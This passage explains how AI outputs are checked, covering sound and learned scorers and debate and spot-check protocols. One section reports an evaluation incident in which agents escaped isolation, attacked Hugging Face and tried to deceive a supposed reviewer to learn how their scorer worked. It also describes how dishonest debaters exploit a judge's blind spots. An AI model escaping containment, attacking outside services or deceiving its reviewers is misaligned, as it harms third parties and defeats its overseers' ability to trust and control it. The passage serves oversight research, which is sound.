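A sound check never accepts an answer that fails its criterion. Its false-positive rate is zero, so e is zero and the risk does not grow with N. A proof assistant is sound in this sense, and so is a program that runs a fixed set of tests, if passing those tests is the whole task.

Reddy M and Karmakar compared sound and learned checks by searching for short programs that turned given inputs into given outputs. When they chose among candidates by running them, the share of correct outputs rose from 8% with one candidate to 83% with 2,048. When they used a simple learned scorer instead, the share peaked at around 512 candidates and had fallen to 10% by 2,048. In a richer language with about ten billion possible programs, the simple scorer's results levelled off rather than collapsing, and a stronger learned scorer was still selecting better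 programs at 4,096 candidates. A learned judge may therefore be good enough for the amount of search a developer plans.

The comparison also favours execution by design, because the same tests supplied the reward and defined the true score. A program that passes every test despite having a bug counts as a success on both measures, so the comparison cannot reveal the error. The same problem arises when a gold judge shares the training judge's bias.

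*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, found similar limits. Formal checks can come with proofs, but the proofs apply only if the written criteria, the robot's estimate of its surroundings and the physical assumptions match the real task. In the survey, checks that needed fewer resources and were available more often tended to give less information about whether the robot had done the job.

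A sound criterion also needs a scorer that the model cannot tamper with. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

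Many of these agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They had already found a shortcut that would probably have earned a passing score, but they wrongly believed that a language model would also read the record of their work to check how they got the result. So they put a lot of effort into deceiving a reviewer that OpenAI had apparently not implemented. METR cautions that its investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis, and that their data missed a small part of the activity.

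The incident undermines the assumption that s, the share of samples that contain an exploit, stays low. Agents that know how a scorer works can target its weaknesses and share what they find. If s rises from one in 1,000 to nearly one, holding the risk to 1% over 10,000 samples requires a false-positive rate of about one in a million. However, the incident happened in an evaluation, so it does not show what a policy would do to its reward during training.

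### Structuring the task so that a weak judge is enough

A developer can give the judge less to do instead of making it stronger. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a human or a weaker model decides who is right. The hope is that the honest debater can show the judge exactly where the other went wrong.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved a version of this. They modelled a task as a computation of T steps, some of which ask a question of human judgment that is l symbols long. One debater writes out the whole computation and the other points to a step it believes is wrong. The judge checks only that step. The theorem gives the following limits on the work, leaving out constant factors:

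honest debater's work: T log T

judge's work: l log T

questions of human judgment: a number that does not depend on T

The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater does not need vastly more computation than the task itself, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge does only slightly more work for a task a thousand times as long. The result also covers tasks where a debater proposes its own solution, if a person could in principle check the full argument for it.

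Human judgments vary, so a second theorem treats each answer as random. It requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the probabilities of the answers changes the probability of the final result by less than K times as much. The number of judgments then grows as K² but still does not grow with T. Even with K = 1, however, the published protocol requires roughly 20 million samples of human judgment on the disputed step, more than anyone would collect in practice.

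The proof also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately and that the judge's own answers are right, or right on average in the random version. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open what happens if the judge is consistently wrong about some questions, as in reward hacking. A dishonest debater could then put its false step on a question the judge gets wrong, and pointing to that step would not help the honest debater. The theorem shows that the judge's work need not grow much with the length of the task, but not that a fallible judge stays safe as the debaters get more practice against it.

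Writing out the whole argument also takes a lot of compute. An older form of debate lets the debaters split a claim into smaller ones and examine only one branch, but a dishonest debater can exploit this. For example, a debater might claim that a large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors may be infeasible. The debater can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that none of the ranges contains one. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but cannot tell which.

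*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way around this. A prover splits the claim into parts, and an estimator gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then has to pick a part whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. In the primes example, the estimator can assign each range a small chance of containing a factor. The prover cannot find the factor either, so it cannot reliably exploit the error.

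This protocol requires stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the parts cannot change the conclusion much. For example, if two-thirds of a large set of studies support a drug, the majority verdict stays the same when a few turn out to be flawed. A number ρ limits this sensitivity, and it is 4 in that example. If every correct argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. An earlier definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrected.

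The method can reduce the total work, but it shifts much of that work to the estimator. An honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks by a factor of ρ with each level of splitting, so the estimator has to be more precise to keep a dishonest prover from doing as well. The bound on the estimator's compute grows by a factor of at least ρ² per level, which is 16 when ρ is 4. Compute still has to grow with the difficulty of the argument, but the estimator uses it instead of the final judge.

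In a debate, the judge's share of the work can be very small. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how many bits of a debate a judge has to read. If a circuit with S logic gates can compute the answer, log₂ S + 3 bits are enough, which is 23 bits for a million gates and 33 for a billion. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show whether real models could conduct such a debate.

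Debate also needs two equally able models, one of which tells the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubted that this is realistic, and in *How to Avoid Debate* they designed protocols that use a single untrusted model. One group of these protocols applies to robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the human judgments are wrong. A dishonest model has to falsify more than that fraction to change the result, so its errors are easier to find with spot checks.

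Here the formula from the start helps the judge instead of the policy. If a model has to falsify at least 1% of the answers, a judge that checks k of them at random finds a false one with probability at least 1 − 0.99^k. About 460 checks give a 99% chance of finding one, whether the model supplied ten thousand answers or ten million. The full protocols need more than these checks, because the judge also has to confirm that the model asked the right questions.

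This does not work for every task. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol can cover all computations that rely on outside judgments. If the result depends on every judgment being right, the judge may have to check them all. A long informal proof is similar, since one false step can invalidate it.
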